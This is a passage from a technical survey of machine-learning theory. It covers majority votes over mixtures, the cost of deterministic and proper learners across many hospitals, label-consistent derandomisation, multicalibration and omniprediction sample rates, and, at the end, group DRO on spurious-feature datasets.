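An average of yes-or-no answers is a fraction, and rounding it at one half gives a majority vote. If the vote is wrong about a patient, at least half of the mixture is wrong about that patient. The vote's error (0 or 1) is therefore at most twice the share of the mixture that is wrong. Averaging over the patients at hospital i gives

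L_i(vote) ≤ 2·L_i(p) ≤ 2·(OPT + epsilon).

This holds at every hospital at once. The factor of 2 doesn't grow with the number of hospitals, unlike the factor of 2k for a single hypothesis drawn from the mixture.

The doubling does little harm when OPT is close to zero. If the learner trains a mixture to within epsilon/4 of OPT, the vote's worst-case error is at most 2·OPT + epsilon/2, which is within OPT + epsilon whenever OPT is at most epsilon/2. But when OPT is 0.3, the bound is above 0.6, which is worse than tossing a coin.

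The vote's error can be almost twice the mixture's. Suppose a mixture has 101 classifiers, and 51 of them are wrong about the same 59% of a hospital's patients, while all 101 are right about the rest. The mixture's expected error is 0.298 and the vote's is 0.59. The vote can also be much better than the mixture, as in the earlier example where each of k classifiers fails at a different hospital and the vote makes no mistakes. We can't tell from the mixture's guarantee which will happen, but we can find out by testing the vote on new patients from each hospital, which takes only about (ln k)/epsilon^2 examples per hospital.

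### Returning one member of H

A learner could instead look for a single good hypothesis in H, but this can take on the order of d·k/epsilon^2 examples, even with on-demand sampling.

The proof in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* uses a class H of 2^d hypotheses and a loss that is always −1 or 1. For each new case, the loss of each hypothesis is drawn independently. One hypothesis, h*, has an average loss of 0 on every distribution. The others form k equal groups, and a hypothesis in group i has an average loss of 8·epsilon on distribution i and 0 on the others. OPT is therefore 0, and h* is the only epsilon-optimal member of H.

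To find h*, the learner has to rule out all k groups. It can only rule out group i with examples from distribution i, because the group's members behave exactly like h* on all the others. The probability that any one member looks as good as h* by luck on m examples from distribution i shrinks roughly like e^(−c·m·epsilon^2) for some constant c. The group has about 2^d/k members, so some of them will look as good as h* until m reaches about ln(2^d/k)/epsilon^2, which is on the order of d/epsilon^2 if d is much larger than log k. The learner needs that many examples from each of the k distributions.

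The formal argument swaps the observed losses of h* with those of one member of group i. If m is small, the swapped data are not much less likely than the original data. A learner that often returns h* must then return that member with a probability that isn't much smaller. This holds for every member of the group, so for a large group these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

If k is at least 8, a randomised learner needs no examples here, because it can pick a hypothesis uniformly at random from H. Fewer than one in k of the hypotheses belong to group i, so the expected loss on distribution i is below 8·epsilon/k, which is at most epsilon. The problem is also easy for a deterministic learner that can use functions outside H. The loss in this construction equals the prediction, so always predicting −1 gives the lowest possible loss everywhere.

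The barrier therefore applies to learners that must be both deterministic and proper. The paper's 2024 conference abstract described the result as showing that randomisation is necessary. The version revised in August 2025 describes improper learning as necessary, which fits the theorem better.

The rate can't be much worse than d·k/epsilon^2, because a fixed dataset of about that size is enough for a proper learner. However, the proved minimum is only d·k/(240,000·epsilon^2), or about 200 examples for d = 100, k = 50 and epsilon just below 0.01.

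### When no fast conversion exists

Functions outside H avoid this problem, but Larsen and colleagues found that computing a good deterministic function of any kind can take too long, even if the learner knows all k distributions exactly.

Their construction starts with a collection of sets of patient types. For each set, two hospitals see only the types in that set, all equally often. At one hospital every patient develops sepsis, and at the other none does. If a classifier answers yes for a share s of the types in the set, its error is 1 − s at the first hospital and s at the second. The larger of these is 1/2 if the classifier answers yes for exactly half of the set, and more than 1/2 otherwise. So a classifier has a worst-case error of 1/2 across all the hospitals only if it splits every set evenly. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an error of 1/2 at every hospital.

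Suppose there are three patient types, A, B and C, and the sets are all three pairs. This makes six hospitals. A classifier that answers yes for A and C and no for B has these errors:

| Pair | Answers | Error where everyone has sepsis | Error where nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes, no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, C | no, yes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, C | yes, yes | 0 | 1 |

No other classifier does better. There are three types and only two possible answers, so every classifier gives two of the types the same answer, and it is then wrong about every patient at one of the hospitals for that pair. OPT is therefore 1, and any function counts as a deterministic solution.

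Now suppose there are four types, and the pairs form a cycle: A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A. Alternating the answers (yes, no, yes, no) gives each pair one yes and one no, so the error is 1/2 at all eight hospitals. If H contains every labelling, OPT is 1/2. Two of the 16 labellings achieve it, and the other 14 have a worst-case error of 1.

A randomised learner can toss a coin in both examples without knowing whether an even split exists, but a deterministic learner has to find the split whenever there is one. A good randomised solution may not help it do so. In the cycle, choosing between "yes for everyone" and "no for everyone" with equal probability has an expected error of 1/2 at every hospital, which is the best possible. But these two classifiers tie in a majority vote, and breaking the tie the same way for every patient gives an error of 1 at four hospitals.

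For pairs, finding an even split is easy. We pick an answer for one type, give the opposite answer to each type paired with it, and continue until we finish or reach a contradiction. For larger sets the problem can be NP-hard. Larsen and colleagues rely on a 2011 theorem by Moses Charikar, Alantha Newman and Aleksandar Nikolov. For n sets drawn from n types, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some labelling splits every set evenly from collections in which every labelling leaves some set with at least c·√n more of one answer than the other, where c is a constant.

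In collections of the second kind, every classifier has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 + c/(2√n). If epsilon is smaller than c/(2√n), the worst-case error of a deterministic learner's output shows which kind of collection the learner was given, because that error is at most 1/2 + epsilon only when an even split exists. Checking that error is quick, so a fast deterministic learner would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

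The theorem assumes that BPP ≠ NP. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with probability at least 2/3 of a correct answer on each input. Most researchers expect that this class contains no NP-hard problems. Let n be the smallest of d, k and 1/epsilon, and suppose we can quickly find n points that H shatters, as we can for linear classifiers, for example. Then any learner that returns a deterministic solution with probability at least 2/3 needs time that grows faster than every fixed power of n, either to train or to evaluate the classifier. The theorem counts evaluation time because a learner could otherwise postpone the search until a patient arrives.

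The earlier result by Chen, Lucier and colleagues concerned the search for a good member of H. This theorem also covers functions outside H, so no fast way of combining hypotheses, including majority votes, can produce a deterministic solution for every problem. The theorem does not rule out a learner that uses few examples but computes for a very long time.

It also doesn't make coarse solutions hard to find. Suppose there are 10,000 patient types and 10,000 sets of 5,000 types each. If we toss a coin once for each type and keep the answers, a typical set has an imbalance of about 70, which gives a worst-case error of about 0.507 at its two hospitals. The worst error across all the sets is around 0.53. The problem becomes hard when we want to get much closer to 1/2 than this.

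Larsen and colleagues also extend the construction to lower values of OPT by adding an easy type of patient that every hospital labels the same way. If 90% of the patients at each hospital are easy, OPT falls from 1/2 to 0.05, and the gap the learner has to detect is a tenth as large. At OPT = 0 no hard patients remain, which is consistent with the majority vote succeeding there.

### Storing one answer for each record

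In this construction, hospitals give opposite labels to identical records. Larsen and colleagues call distributions *label-consistent* if a given record has the same probability of each label in all of them. Label-consistent hospitals can see very different mixes of patients, but a record with a 20% risk of sepsis at one hospital has a 20% risk at all of them. The true risk doesn't have to follow any rule in H.

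With label-consistent distributions, a short algorithm converts any randomised solution into a deterministic one:

1. Train a randomised solution with tolerance epsilon/2.
2. Draw about ln^2(k/(epsilon·delta))/epsilon^2 new labelled examples from each distribution. If one label clearly outnumbers the other for some record, make it the permanent answer for that record.
3. For each remaining record, draw one hypothesis from the mixture and store its answer permanently.

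The third step works like tossing a coin once for each patient type. For any record, the stored answer has the same expected error as the mixture. A hospital's total error therefore equals the mixture's on average, and we need to know how far it can differ from that average.

Let b(x) be the distance between 1/2 and the probability of sepsis for record x, and let D_i(x) be the share of patients at hospital i who have that record. The better answer for x is wrong with probability 1/2 − b(x), and the other one with probability 1/2 + b(x). The random choice for x can therefore change the hospital's error by at most 2·b(x)·D_i(x). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the total exceeds its average by more than epsilon/2:

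probability ≤ exp(−epsilon^2 / (2·S)), where S is the sum of (2·b(x)·D_i(x))^2 over all records x.

With 10,000 equally common records, S is at most 1/10,000. At epsilon = 0.05, the probability is below 0.000004 for one hospital and below 0.0002 for at least one of 50. With ten equally common records, S could be as high as 0.1. The bound is useless in that case, because one unlucky draw could give the wrong answer to a tenth of the patients.

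The second step deals with the common records. Call a record *heavily biased* if, at some hospital i,

b(x)^2·D_i(x) > epsilon^2 / (8·ln(4k/delta)).

With k = 50 and both tolerances at 0.05, a record with a 20% risk of sepsis is heavily biased if more than about 0.04% of patients in at least one hospital share that record. For a record with a 45% risk, the threshold is about 1.5%.

For a record that isn't heavily biased, (2·b(x)·D_i(x))^2 is at most D_i(x)·epsilon^2/(2·ln(4k/delta)). The shares D_i(x) add up to at most 1, so S is at most epsilon^2/(2·ln(4k/delta)). Hoeffding's inequality then gives a probability of at most delta/(4k) for one hospital, and so at most delta/4 across all k.

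The algorithm also has to recognise the heavily biased records. As with the two coins, finding the more likely label for a record takes about 1/b(x)^2 observations of it. A sample of about 1/epsilon^2 patients from hospital i contains the record about D_i(x)/epsilon^2 times, which is enough when b(x)^2·D_i(x) is larger than about epsilon^2. So, apart from logarithmic factors, a random answer does little damage on the records whose more likely label we can't determine.

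Suppose the algorithm's unspecified constant is 1, which is smaller than the proof requires. With the same tolerances and 50 hospitals, a record seen 100 times gets a permanent answer if at least 66 of its labels agree, and a record seen 400 times gets one if at least 232 agree.

These permanent answers require label consistency. If the risk for a record is the same everywhere, its more likely label is the best answer at every hospital, and the algorithm does at least as well on that record as any hypothesis in the mixture. If patients with a common record usually have sepsis at one hospital and usually don't at another, no single answer is best at both, and a stored random answer could be very bad for one of them. Every record in the four-type cycle is like this.

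The extra examples number about k/epsilon^2, up to logarithmic factors, so the whole procedure still needs about (d + k)/epsilon^2 examples. For label-consistent distributions, a deterministic solution needs essentially no more data than a randomised one.

### Replacing the stored answers with a formula

A record with 100 yes-or-no measurements can take about 10^30 different values, far too many to store an answer for each. Larsen and colleagues replace the table with a *hash function*, a formula that converts each record into a number that looks random. They treat the record as a whole number x, choose a prime p larger than the number of possible records, and compute

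q(x) = a_0 + a_1·x + a_2·x^2 + ... + a_(r−1)·x^(r−1), keeping only the remainder after division by p.

The learner picks the coefficients of q at random once and stores them. The classifier answers yes for x if q(x)/p is below the share of the mixture that answers yes for x. The same x always gives the same q(x)/p and therefore the same answer.

The values of q for any r different records are independent. This is weaker than full independence, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality still holds, and r of about 2·ln(4k/delta) is enough. With 50 hospitals and delta = 0.05, 18 coefficients replace 10^30 stored answers. The number of examples needed grows by one more logarithmic factor.

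The hospital still has to store the whole mixture and run all its hypotheses for each patient whose record has no permanent answer. The classifier always gives identical records the same answer. But two patients whose records differ only in pulse, 81 for one and 82 for the other, may get different answers because of the hash function, which is hard to justify to either of them.

### Where the labels agree

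Hospitals may not be label-consistent in practice. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study how to build diagnostic tools for rural populations using data from large medical centres. They point out that facilities collect specimens by different methods and with different batches of chemicals, and that patients at different facilities differ in diet, environmental exposures and genes. The same test result can therefore mean different risks at different hospitals.

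Adding the hospital's name to the record would make the distributions label-consistent, because no two hospitals would then share a record. But the function could then give different answers for the same measurements at different hospitals, so it would amount to a separate predictor for each hospital.

The assumption holds automatically for groups within one population if the record shows who belongs to which group. A 70-year-old woman has the same risk whether we count her among women or among people over 65. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studies this case. The predictor's loss on each group is compared with that of the best hypothesis for that group, and the gap is weighted by the group's share of the population. The groups may overlap, and there may be infinitely many of them. If the collection of groups has VC dimension d_G and H has VC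 dimension d_H, about (d_G + d_H)/epsilon^2 examples are enough for a randomised predictor, and also for a deterministic one if the records can be put in order.

Okoroafor's method puts the records in order, so the number of possible records doesn't have to be finite. For example, it can sort patients by age, then by pulse among patients of the same age, and so on. It then cuts the sorted list into cells that each contain a small share of the population, and stores one random choice per cell instead of one per record. Noarov and Roth had used this kind of rounding to make calibrated predictors deterministic.

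A very common record can't be split between cells, so the method handles such records separately. For each one, it uses a new sample to estimate the difference between the expected losses of answering yes and no. If the difference is clearly not zero, the method fixes the answer with the lower expected loss. Otherwise, the difference is so small that a random choice adds little loss.

The resulting function is slow to evaluate, taking about n^2 steps, where n is the number of training examples. With d_G = 50, d_H = 100 and epsilon = 0.05, n is about 60,000 even if we ignore constants and logarithms, so one prediction takes about 3.6 billion evaluations of stored groups and hypotheses.

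### Classes that contain their own majority votes

A majority vote can be a proper solution if H is *majority-closed*, meaning that the vote of any members of H is also in H. Threshold rules have this property because a number is above most of their cut-offs exactly when it is above the median cut-off, so the vote is another threshold rule. Intervals don't have it. For example, the numbers that lie in at least two of the intervals from 1 to 2, from 4 to 5 and from 1 to 5 are those between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5, which don't form an interval.

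Dwork and colleagues use this property for hospitals that supply no data. Their learner has to do nearly as well at an unseen hospital as the worst hypothesis in H whose error is at most beta at every observed hospital. Any member of H that meets this limit succeeds, so they want a proper solution.

Suppose some hypothesis in H has error at most alpha at each of the k observed hospitals, and beta is greater than 2·alpha. Dwork and colleagues prove that if H is majority-closed, (d + k)/(beta − 2·alpha)^2 examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find a hypothesis in H with error at most beta at each of these hospitals. The learner trains a mixture whose expected error is at most alpha + (beta − 2·alpha)/2 = beta/2 at each hospital, then takes its majority vote. The vote has at most twice the mixture's error, so at most beta, and it belongs to H because H is majority-closed.

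For general classes, the learner can need about beta·k·d/(beta − alpha)^2 examples. With d = 100, k = 50, alpha = 0.02 and beta = 0.10, this is about 78,000 examples, compared with about 42,000 for a majority-closed class. The difference grows with d and k.

Dwork and colleagues call majority closure a strong condition because the vote may involve very many hypotheses and must still belong to the original class. The factor of 2 also remains, so this gives a deterministic solution with loss at most OPT + epsilon only when alpha is very small. The class used to prove the d·k/epsilon^2 bound isn't majority-closed. Its hypotheses also do only about as well as random guessing, so a vote with twice their error would be useless.

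### Deterministic learners without these conditions

It is still unclear how many examples a deterministic learner needs when hospitals may disagree about labels, H is a general class, and the learner can return any function and has unlimited compute. The number lies between (d + k)/epsilon^2 and d·k/epsilon^2, up to logarithms. Larsen and colleagues posed the question in 2024, asking in particular about learners that use H only to minimise weighted averages, and nobody appears to have answered it by late 2026.

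The existing results don't clearly settle how much extra data a deterministic predictor needs. The d·k/epsilon^2 lower bound assumes that the learner returns a member of H, and the hardness theorem concerns computing time. But Lu and colleagues proved that determinism requires extra data in their calibration problem, whatever function the learner returns, so even unlimited computation doesn't always remove the need for it. Their proof requires the number of groups to grow at least as a power of 1/epsilon. With a fixed number of groups, a learner can divide the patients by which groups they belong to and predict the average outcome in each part, which gives a deterministic predictor from about 1/epsilon^2 examples.

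## Calibration across groups: many objectives on one distribution

Computing a deterministic predictor can be hard when hospitals attach opposite labels to identical records. Such conflicts can't occur when every objective concerns the same population, even if there are thousands of objectives. The most studied problem of this kind is calibration within many groups of patients at once.

### Calibration error

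As explained earlier, a predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. To measure how far a predictor h falls short, we take each value v that it outputs and find the gap between v and the outcome rate among patients who receive v. The *expected calibration error* adds up these gaps, weighting each by the share of patients who receive v:

ECE(h) = sum over v of | E[ 1{h(x) = v}·(v − y) ] |,

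where 1{h(x) = v} is 1 if the forecast is v and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two thirds of a hospital's patients are under 65 and have a 10% risk of sepsis, and the rest have a 40% risk. A forecast of 20% for every patient has a calibration error of 0, because 20% of all patients develop sepsis. But it is 10 percentage points too high for the younger patients and 20 too low for the older ones.

*Multicalibration*, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a collection G. The error is the largest calibration error of any group, weighted by the group's size:

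max over g in G of [ sum over v of | E[ g(x)·1{h(x) = v}·(v − y) ] | ],

where g(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. In the example, this is 0.2/3, or about 0.067, for the older patients, and the same for the younger ones. Forecasting 10% and 40% brings both to 0.

With two separate age groups, the hospital could recalibrate the forecasts for each. Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that this fails when groups overlap or there are too many to list. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes belongs to at least three groups, and correcting the forecasts for one may introduce errors in another.

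Because the definition weights errors by group size, it does little for small groups. A group with 1% of patients has a weighted error of at most 0.01, so at epsilon = 0.05 a predictor could be completely wrong about every member and still pass. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore define a conditional version, which measures the error within each protected group as if that group were the whole population. The learner then has to sample from each protected group separately, which turns the groups back into k distributions. In their bound for randomised predictors, the total number of examples grows roughly in proportion to the number of protected groups.

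### One objective for each group, level and direction

To write multicalibration as a multi-objective problem, Haghtalab and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, or levels. There is one objective for each combination of a group S, a level v and a direction i, which is +1 or −1. Its loss on a patient is

0.5 + 0.5·i·(h(x) − y) if x is in S and h(x) is in v, and 0.5 otherwise.

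With i = +1, the expected loss is above 0.5 when the forecasts at that level are too high on average for that group. With i = −1, it is above 0.5 when they are too low. Fifty groups, 100 levels and two values of i give 10,000 objectives, all on one distribution. H contains every function from records to probabilities.

OPT is exactly 0.5. For any predictor, the losses for the two directions add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The true conditional probability, the actual risk for each record, has a loss of 0.5 on every objective because it is neither too high nor too low on average in any set of records. A predictor is therefore epsilon-optimal exactly when its bias at each level of each group, weighted by the share of patients involved, is at most 2·epsilon.

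In the earlier problems, OPT was unknown because the populations could conflict. Here one predictor, the true risk for every record, is best on every objective. No one can learn it when most records appear once or not at all, so the learner looks for a coarser predictor that is right on average wherever the objectives measure its error.

These losses limit the largest bias at any one level, while the expected calibration error sums the biases over all levels. With about 1/epsilon levels, each bias has to be around epsilon^2 to keep the sum below epsilon, which requires much more data.

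### Running Hedge separately for each record

In the game between a learner and an adversary, the adversary chooses among the 10,000 objectives and can use Hedge. The learner chooses among all functions from records to levels. With a million possible records and 100 levels, there are 100^1,000,000 such functions. Hedge's regret bound depends on the logarithm of the number of options, and the logarithm here is about 4.6 million.

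Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by running a separate copy of Hedge for each record. Each copy has two options, "the outcome occurs" and "it does not", and its weight on the first is the forecast for that record. Suppose the adversary picks the objective for forecasts that are too high at the 50% level among patients under 65. Hedge then multiplies the odds for every record in that group with a forecast at that level by a fixed factor below 1, and leaves all other forecasts unchanged. With a step size of 0.4, the factor is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, so the forecast falls from 50% to 45%. If the adversary then picks the corresponding objective at the 45% level, the forecast falls to 40%.

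Each copy's regret is at most 2·√(T ln 2) after T rounds. This bound holds for every record, so it holds on average over any population of patients. The true risk has a loss of 0.5 in every round, and comparing the learner with it shows that the learner's average loss is at most OPT + 2·√(ln 2 / T), however many records there are. About 1,100 rounds reduce the excess to 0.05.

The learner needs no examples, since each update uses only the adversary's choice. It also plays a deterministic function in every round, because it uses Hedge's weight directly as the forecast instead of sampling from it. Against a best-responding adversary, the function from one of the rounds is therefore a deterministic solution. The hospital can store the list of corrections and apply them in order for each new patient, instead of storing a forecast for every possible record.

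The adversary still needs data to find the worst objective in each round. About 1/epsilon^3 examples are enough for a bias of at most epsilon at each level. For an expected calibration error of epsilon, epsilon^2 replaces epsilon in this formula, giving about 1/epsilon^6, or a million examples at epsilon = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Two no-regret players need about 1/epsilon^4, or 10,000 at the same epsilon, but their output is randomised.

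### A randomised predictor that cannot be rounded

Training the randomised predictor and then fixing its random choices can fail, although it is the obvious way to save data. In an example from Noarov and Roth, half of the patients have record A and never have the outcome, and the other half have record B and always have it. For A, the randomised predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For B, it forecasts 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise.

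Its calibration error is 0. Among patients who receive a forecast of 1/3, two thirds have record A and one third have record B, so exactly one third have the outcome. The same reasoning works for forecasts of 2/3. But if we fix one of the two forecasts for each record, the error is at least 1/6:

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
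| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Averaging the forecasts doesn't help either. It gives 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B, with an error of 4/9, which is worse than in most rows of the table. Averaging is safe for convex losses, but these losses jump when a forecast moves from one level to another.

A different deterministic predictor, which forecasts 0 for A and 1 for B, is perfect. The example therefore rules out one way of removing randomness but doesn't prove that randomness is needed.

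### The optimal rate with a fixed function

Calibration without groups takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples, because the learner can estimate the overall outcome rate and forecast it for everybody. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration takes about 1/epsilon^3, even with a randomised predictor, once the number of groups grows at least as fast as a certain power of log(1/epsilon). The proof uses about 1/epsilon types of record with steadily rising risks, and a small collection of groups that force a multicalibrated predictor to be nearly right about each type. Finding one type's risk to within about epsilon takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples of that type, so all the types together need about 1/epsilon^3.

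The paper also gives a method that reaches this rate, but its output is randomised. Noarov and Roth reached the same rate with a deterministic predictor two months later, in June 2026.

They first consider a method like the one for label-consistent hospitals, which estimates the answer for common records and stores one random answer for each rare record. Multicalibration makes this harder because the error is a sum of absolute values over about 1/epsilon levels. This sum equals the largest of about 2^(1/epsilon) signed sums, one for each choice of plus or minus at every level, so all of them must be small. A stored random forecast is therefore safe only for a record that covers at most about epsilon^3 of patients.

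At epsilon = 0.1, the target is 1,000 examples, and random forecasts are safe for records that cover up to 0.1% of patients. Estimating a risk directly to within 0.1 takes about 100 observations of the record, so with 1,000 examples, direct estimation works only for records that cover at least 10%. A record that covers 1% of patients is too common for a random forecast and too rare for a direct estimate. Closing this gap with more data would take about 1/epsilon^5 examples, or 100,000.

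Noarov and Roth use whatever the data show about each record, with no cut-off between common and rare:

1. From one sample, compute the outcome rate for each record and put a confidence interval around it. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the interval is about ±0.1 for a record seen 100 times and ±0.3 for one seen ten times. For a record seen once or never, it runs from 0 to 1.
2. On a second sample, play a game that produces a randomised multicalibrated predictor, but allow only forecasts in or very near each record's interval. This restriction costs almost nothing, because the true risk lies in the interval with high probability.
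3. Give each record from the first sample its own cell, and use a third sample to divide the other records into cells by the sorting method from the last section. Store one random number, or *seed*, for each cell. The seed then selects a forecast from the randomised predictor's options for each record in the cell.

Suppose a record covers a share p of patients and the first sample has N examples. The record appears about p·N times, so its possible forecasts span about 1/√(p·N). Fixing its seed can therefore shift the calibration error by about p/√(p·N), whose square is p/N. The shares add up to at most 1, so the squared shifts add up to at most about 1/N, whatever the mix of common and rare records. With N near 1/epsilon^3, this total is small enough to control all the signed sums at once.

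In the example with records A and B, each appears about 500 times in a sample of 1,000. The intervals are about 0.04 wide, near 0 for A and near 1 for B, so the predictor can't use 1/3 or 2/3.

Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the method needs

(1/epsilon + ln|G|) / epsilon^2

examples. At epsilon = 0.05 this comes to about 9,600 for 50 groups and 13,500 for a million. The learner doesn't have to track all the signed sums individually, because it can work out their combined effect from one running total for each group and level. Noarov and Roth also show how to remove the randomness from training, by testing a limited list of seed choices on new examples and keeping the best.

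### One predictor for many later losses

The same method works for any finite list of tests. Each test multiplies the forecast error h(x) − y by a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the record and the forecast, and requires the average to be within epsilon of zero. A list of M tests takes about ln M/epsilon^2 examples, so goals with fewer tests need less data. Multicalibration corresponds to about |G|·2^(1/epsilon) tests, and the extra factor of 1/epsilon comes from the logarithm of 2^(1/epsilon).

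One such goal is *omniprediction*, which means producing a single probability forecast that people with different losses can all use later without retraining. Each user picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. A hospital that assigns a loss of 10 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm should raise the alarm when the forecast is above 1/11, or about 9%, while a hospital that counts both mistakes equally should raise it only above 50%. Each user's expected loss is guaranteed to be at most epsilon above that of the best hypothesis in H for that user's loss.

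To see why calibration helps, suppose outcomes occurred with the forecast probabilities. Each user's action would then do at least as well as any hypothesis in H, because the user chose it to minimize expected loss under the forecast. On the real outcomes, the users' actions will therefore do nearly as well as the hypotheses in H if the expected losses of both are nearly the same as under the forecast.

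For the users' actions, this requires the forecasts to have almost no bias among patients whose forecast is below t, for every cut-off t. For H, the forecast errors must have almost no correlation with a quantity computed from each hypothesis and loss. About 1/epsilon cut-offs need checking, compared with 2^(1/epsilon) signed sums. With 1,000 losses, a million hypotheses and epsilon = 0.05, the formula gives about 9,500 examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

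Earlier deterministic methods for general losses needed far more samples. Noarov and Roth cite a bound with a term of 1/epsilon^10, which is 10 billion at epsilon = 0.1. Their own method matches the best randomised rate, which grows as 1/epsilon^2.

*Panprediction*, the goal of Balakrishnan and colleagues for the intensive care doctor and the actuary, gives the same guarantee within every group. The tolerance is epsilon/√P for a group that covers a share P of patients. With epsilon = 0.05, it is 0.1 for a group with a quarter of the patients and 0.5 for a group with 1%, which is almost no guarantee. A useful guarantee for small groups therefore requires a much smaller epsilon. In Noarov and Roth's deterministic version, the number of examples needed also grows in inverse proportion to the share of the smallest group.

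### A case where randomness saves data

*Calibrated multiaccuracy* is weaker than multicalibration. The forecasts must be calibrated for the population as a whole, and each group's average forecast error must be close to zero, but a group's errors at different forecast levels may cancel. Suppose half the women have a forecast of 10% and a true risk of 15%, and the other half have a forecast of 30% and a true risk of 25%. Their average error is zero. If the men's errors are the reverse and there are as many men as women at each level, the predictor is also perfectly calibrated overall, so it satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. Lu and colleagues note that the weaker condition is enough for several uses of multicalibration, including omniprediction for important classes of losses.

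In November 2026 they determined how many examples it takes. Up to logarithmic factors, the answers are

- ln|G|/epsilon^2 + 1/epsilon^(5/2) for a randomised predictor,
- ln|G|/epsilon^2 + (ln|G|)^(1/3)/epsilon^(8/3) for a deterministic one, if the number of groups is at least a power of 1/epsilon.

Most of the difference comes from how many levels the final predictor has. Both methods first learn a detailed score for each patient and then reduce it to a few levels. Controlling the calibration error at m levels takes about m/epsilon^2 examples, so fewer levels mean less data. At epsilon = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, including ln|G|, the figures are:

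| Goal | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised | 1/epsilon^(1/2) = 10 | 100,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic | 1/epsilon^(2/3) ≈ 22 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration, randomised or deterministic | 1/epsilon = 100 | 1,000,000 |

Random rounding needs only ten levels because it can leave every patient's average forecast unchanged. With levels at 0.2 and 0.3, a patient with a score of 0.23 gets 0.2 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.23, so no group's average error changes.

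Rounding introduces calibration errors, but they mostly cancel. The patients rounded to 0.3 include some whose scores were lower and some whose scores were higher. Lu and colleagues space the levels so that these errors nearly cancel everywhere except at the two ends of the scale. If the scores are spread evenly, each end holds about 1/m of the patients with an error of about 1/m, so the total error is about 1/m^2. Ordinary rounding to the nearest level can leave an error of about 1/m.

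A fixed function can't split patients with the same record between two levels. Storing one random choice for each record fails because some records are too common for a random choice to work and too rare to estimate well, a problem Noarov and Roth had to overcome. Lu and colleagues sort records into categories, using a number that combines the score with a sample of the group tests, and give each category its average score. With K categories, the error is about √(ln|G|/K^3), which is larger than 1/m^2 when m = K.

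Their lower bound shows that no other deterministic method can do substantially better. The construction uses a list of record types whose known baseline risks rise in equal steps, with each type's true risk slightly above or below its baseline at random. To pass the group tests, a predictor must keep its average forecast close to the baseline for most types. A deterministic predictor has only one forecast per type, so most types get a forecast that no other type shares. The predictor can be calibrated at such a value only if the forecast is on the correct side of that type's baseline. The learner therefore has to find the direction of the shift for most types, which takes about 1/epsilon^2 examples for each.

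A randomised predictor can use the same few forecasts for neighbouring types, with probabilities that differ by type. Its average forecast for each type is still close to the baseline, but calibration at each forecast value is now measured over a mixture of types, so each type's shift matters much less.

For 1,000 groups at epsilon = 0.01, the formulas give about 170,000 examples for a randomized predictor and 480,000 for a deterministic one. The gap disappears when ln|G| reaches about 1/epsilon, or e^100 groups here, and both kinds of predictor then need as much data as multicalibration.

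OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found the construction behind the deterministic method in a run of about 24 hours, after Lu and colleagues had obtained the other bounds. The method can take exponential time, and nobody yet knows a fast method that needs as few examples.

### When there are too many groups to list

The multicalibration methods that reach 1/epsilon^3 go through the groups one by one, which is impossible if G contains, for example, every group that a small decision tree can describe. In October 2026 Okoroafor studied learners that can use G only through an *empirical-risk oracle*, a routine that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. About d/epsilon^3 examples are enough for a collection of groups with VC dimension d, whereas earlier methods of this kind needed at least 1/epsilon^7. The learner can output a fixed function if the records can be put in order.

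The oracle method saves computation but needs more examples. A learner that can go through a list of representative groups needs only about 1/epsilon^3 + d/epsilon^2 examples. With d = 100 and epsilon = 0.05, that is 48,000, compared with 800,000 for the oracle method. Okoroafor proved that, when d is at least about 1/epsilon and at most polynomial in it, no learner that makes polynomially many calls to the oracle can avoid needing these extra examples. The oracle method still takes a lot of computation, since the bound on its number of calls is about d/epsilon^6, or 6.4 billion for these values.

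Okoroafor also found that checking a predictor can be harder than training one. For a predictor with m levels, the multicalibration error is the largest signed sum over all groups and all choices of plus or minus at the m levels. The oracle finds the worst group for one choice of signs, but there are 2^m choices, about a million for 20 levels. For some collections of groups, even approximating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, although the oracle runs quickly. A regulator may therefore have no efficient way to measure the error of someone else's predictor, even though an efficient algorithm could train a good one. With fewer than 4m oracle calls, the regulator can estimate the error to within a factor of √m, about 4.5 for 20 levels, plus a small additive error.

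## What worst-case training does in neural networks

The data requirements in earlier sections assume a hypothesis class that can't fit arbitrary labels, but a large neural network usually can. If it trains for long enough, it labels every training example correctly, and its training loss is then a poor guide to its loss on new cases. This has proved a much bigger problem for the worst group than for the average.

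### Three datasets with a misleading feature

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks in which a feature correlates with the label but doesn't determine it. In the waterbird photographs, the feature is the background. In CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity photographs, the network predicts whether the person has blond hair, and the misleading feature is sex, because only 1,387 of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network reads two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a network can do well by guessing "contradiction" whenever it sees one. In the smallest of the six MultiNLI groups, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

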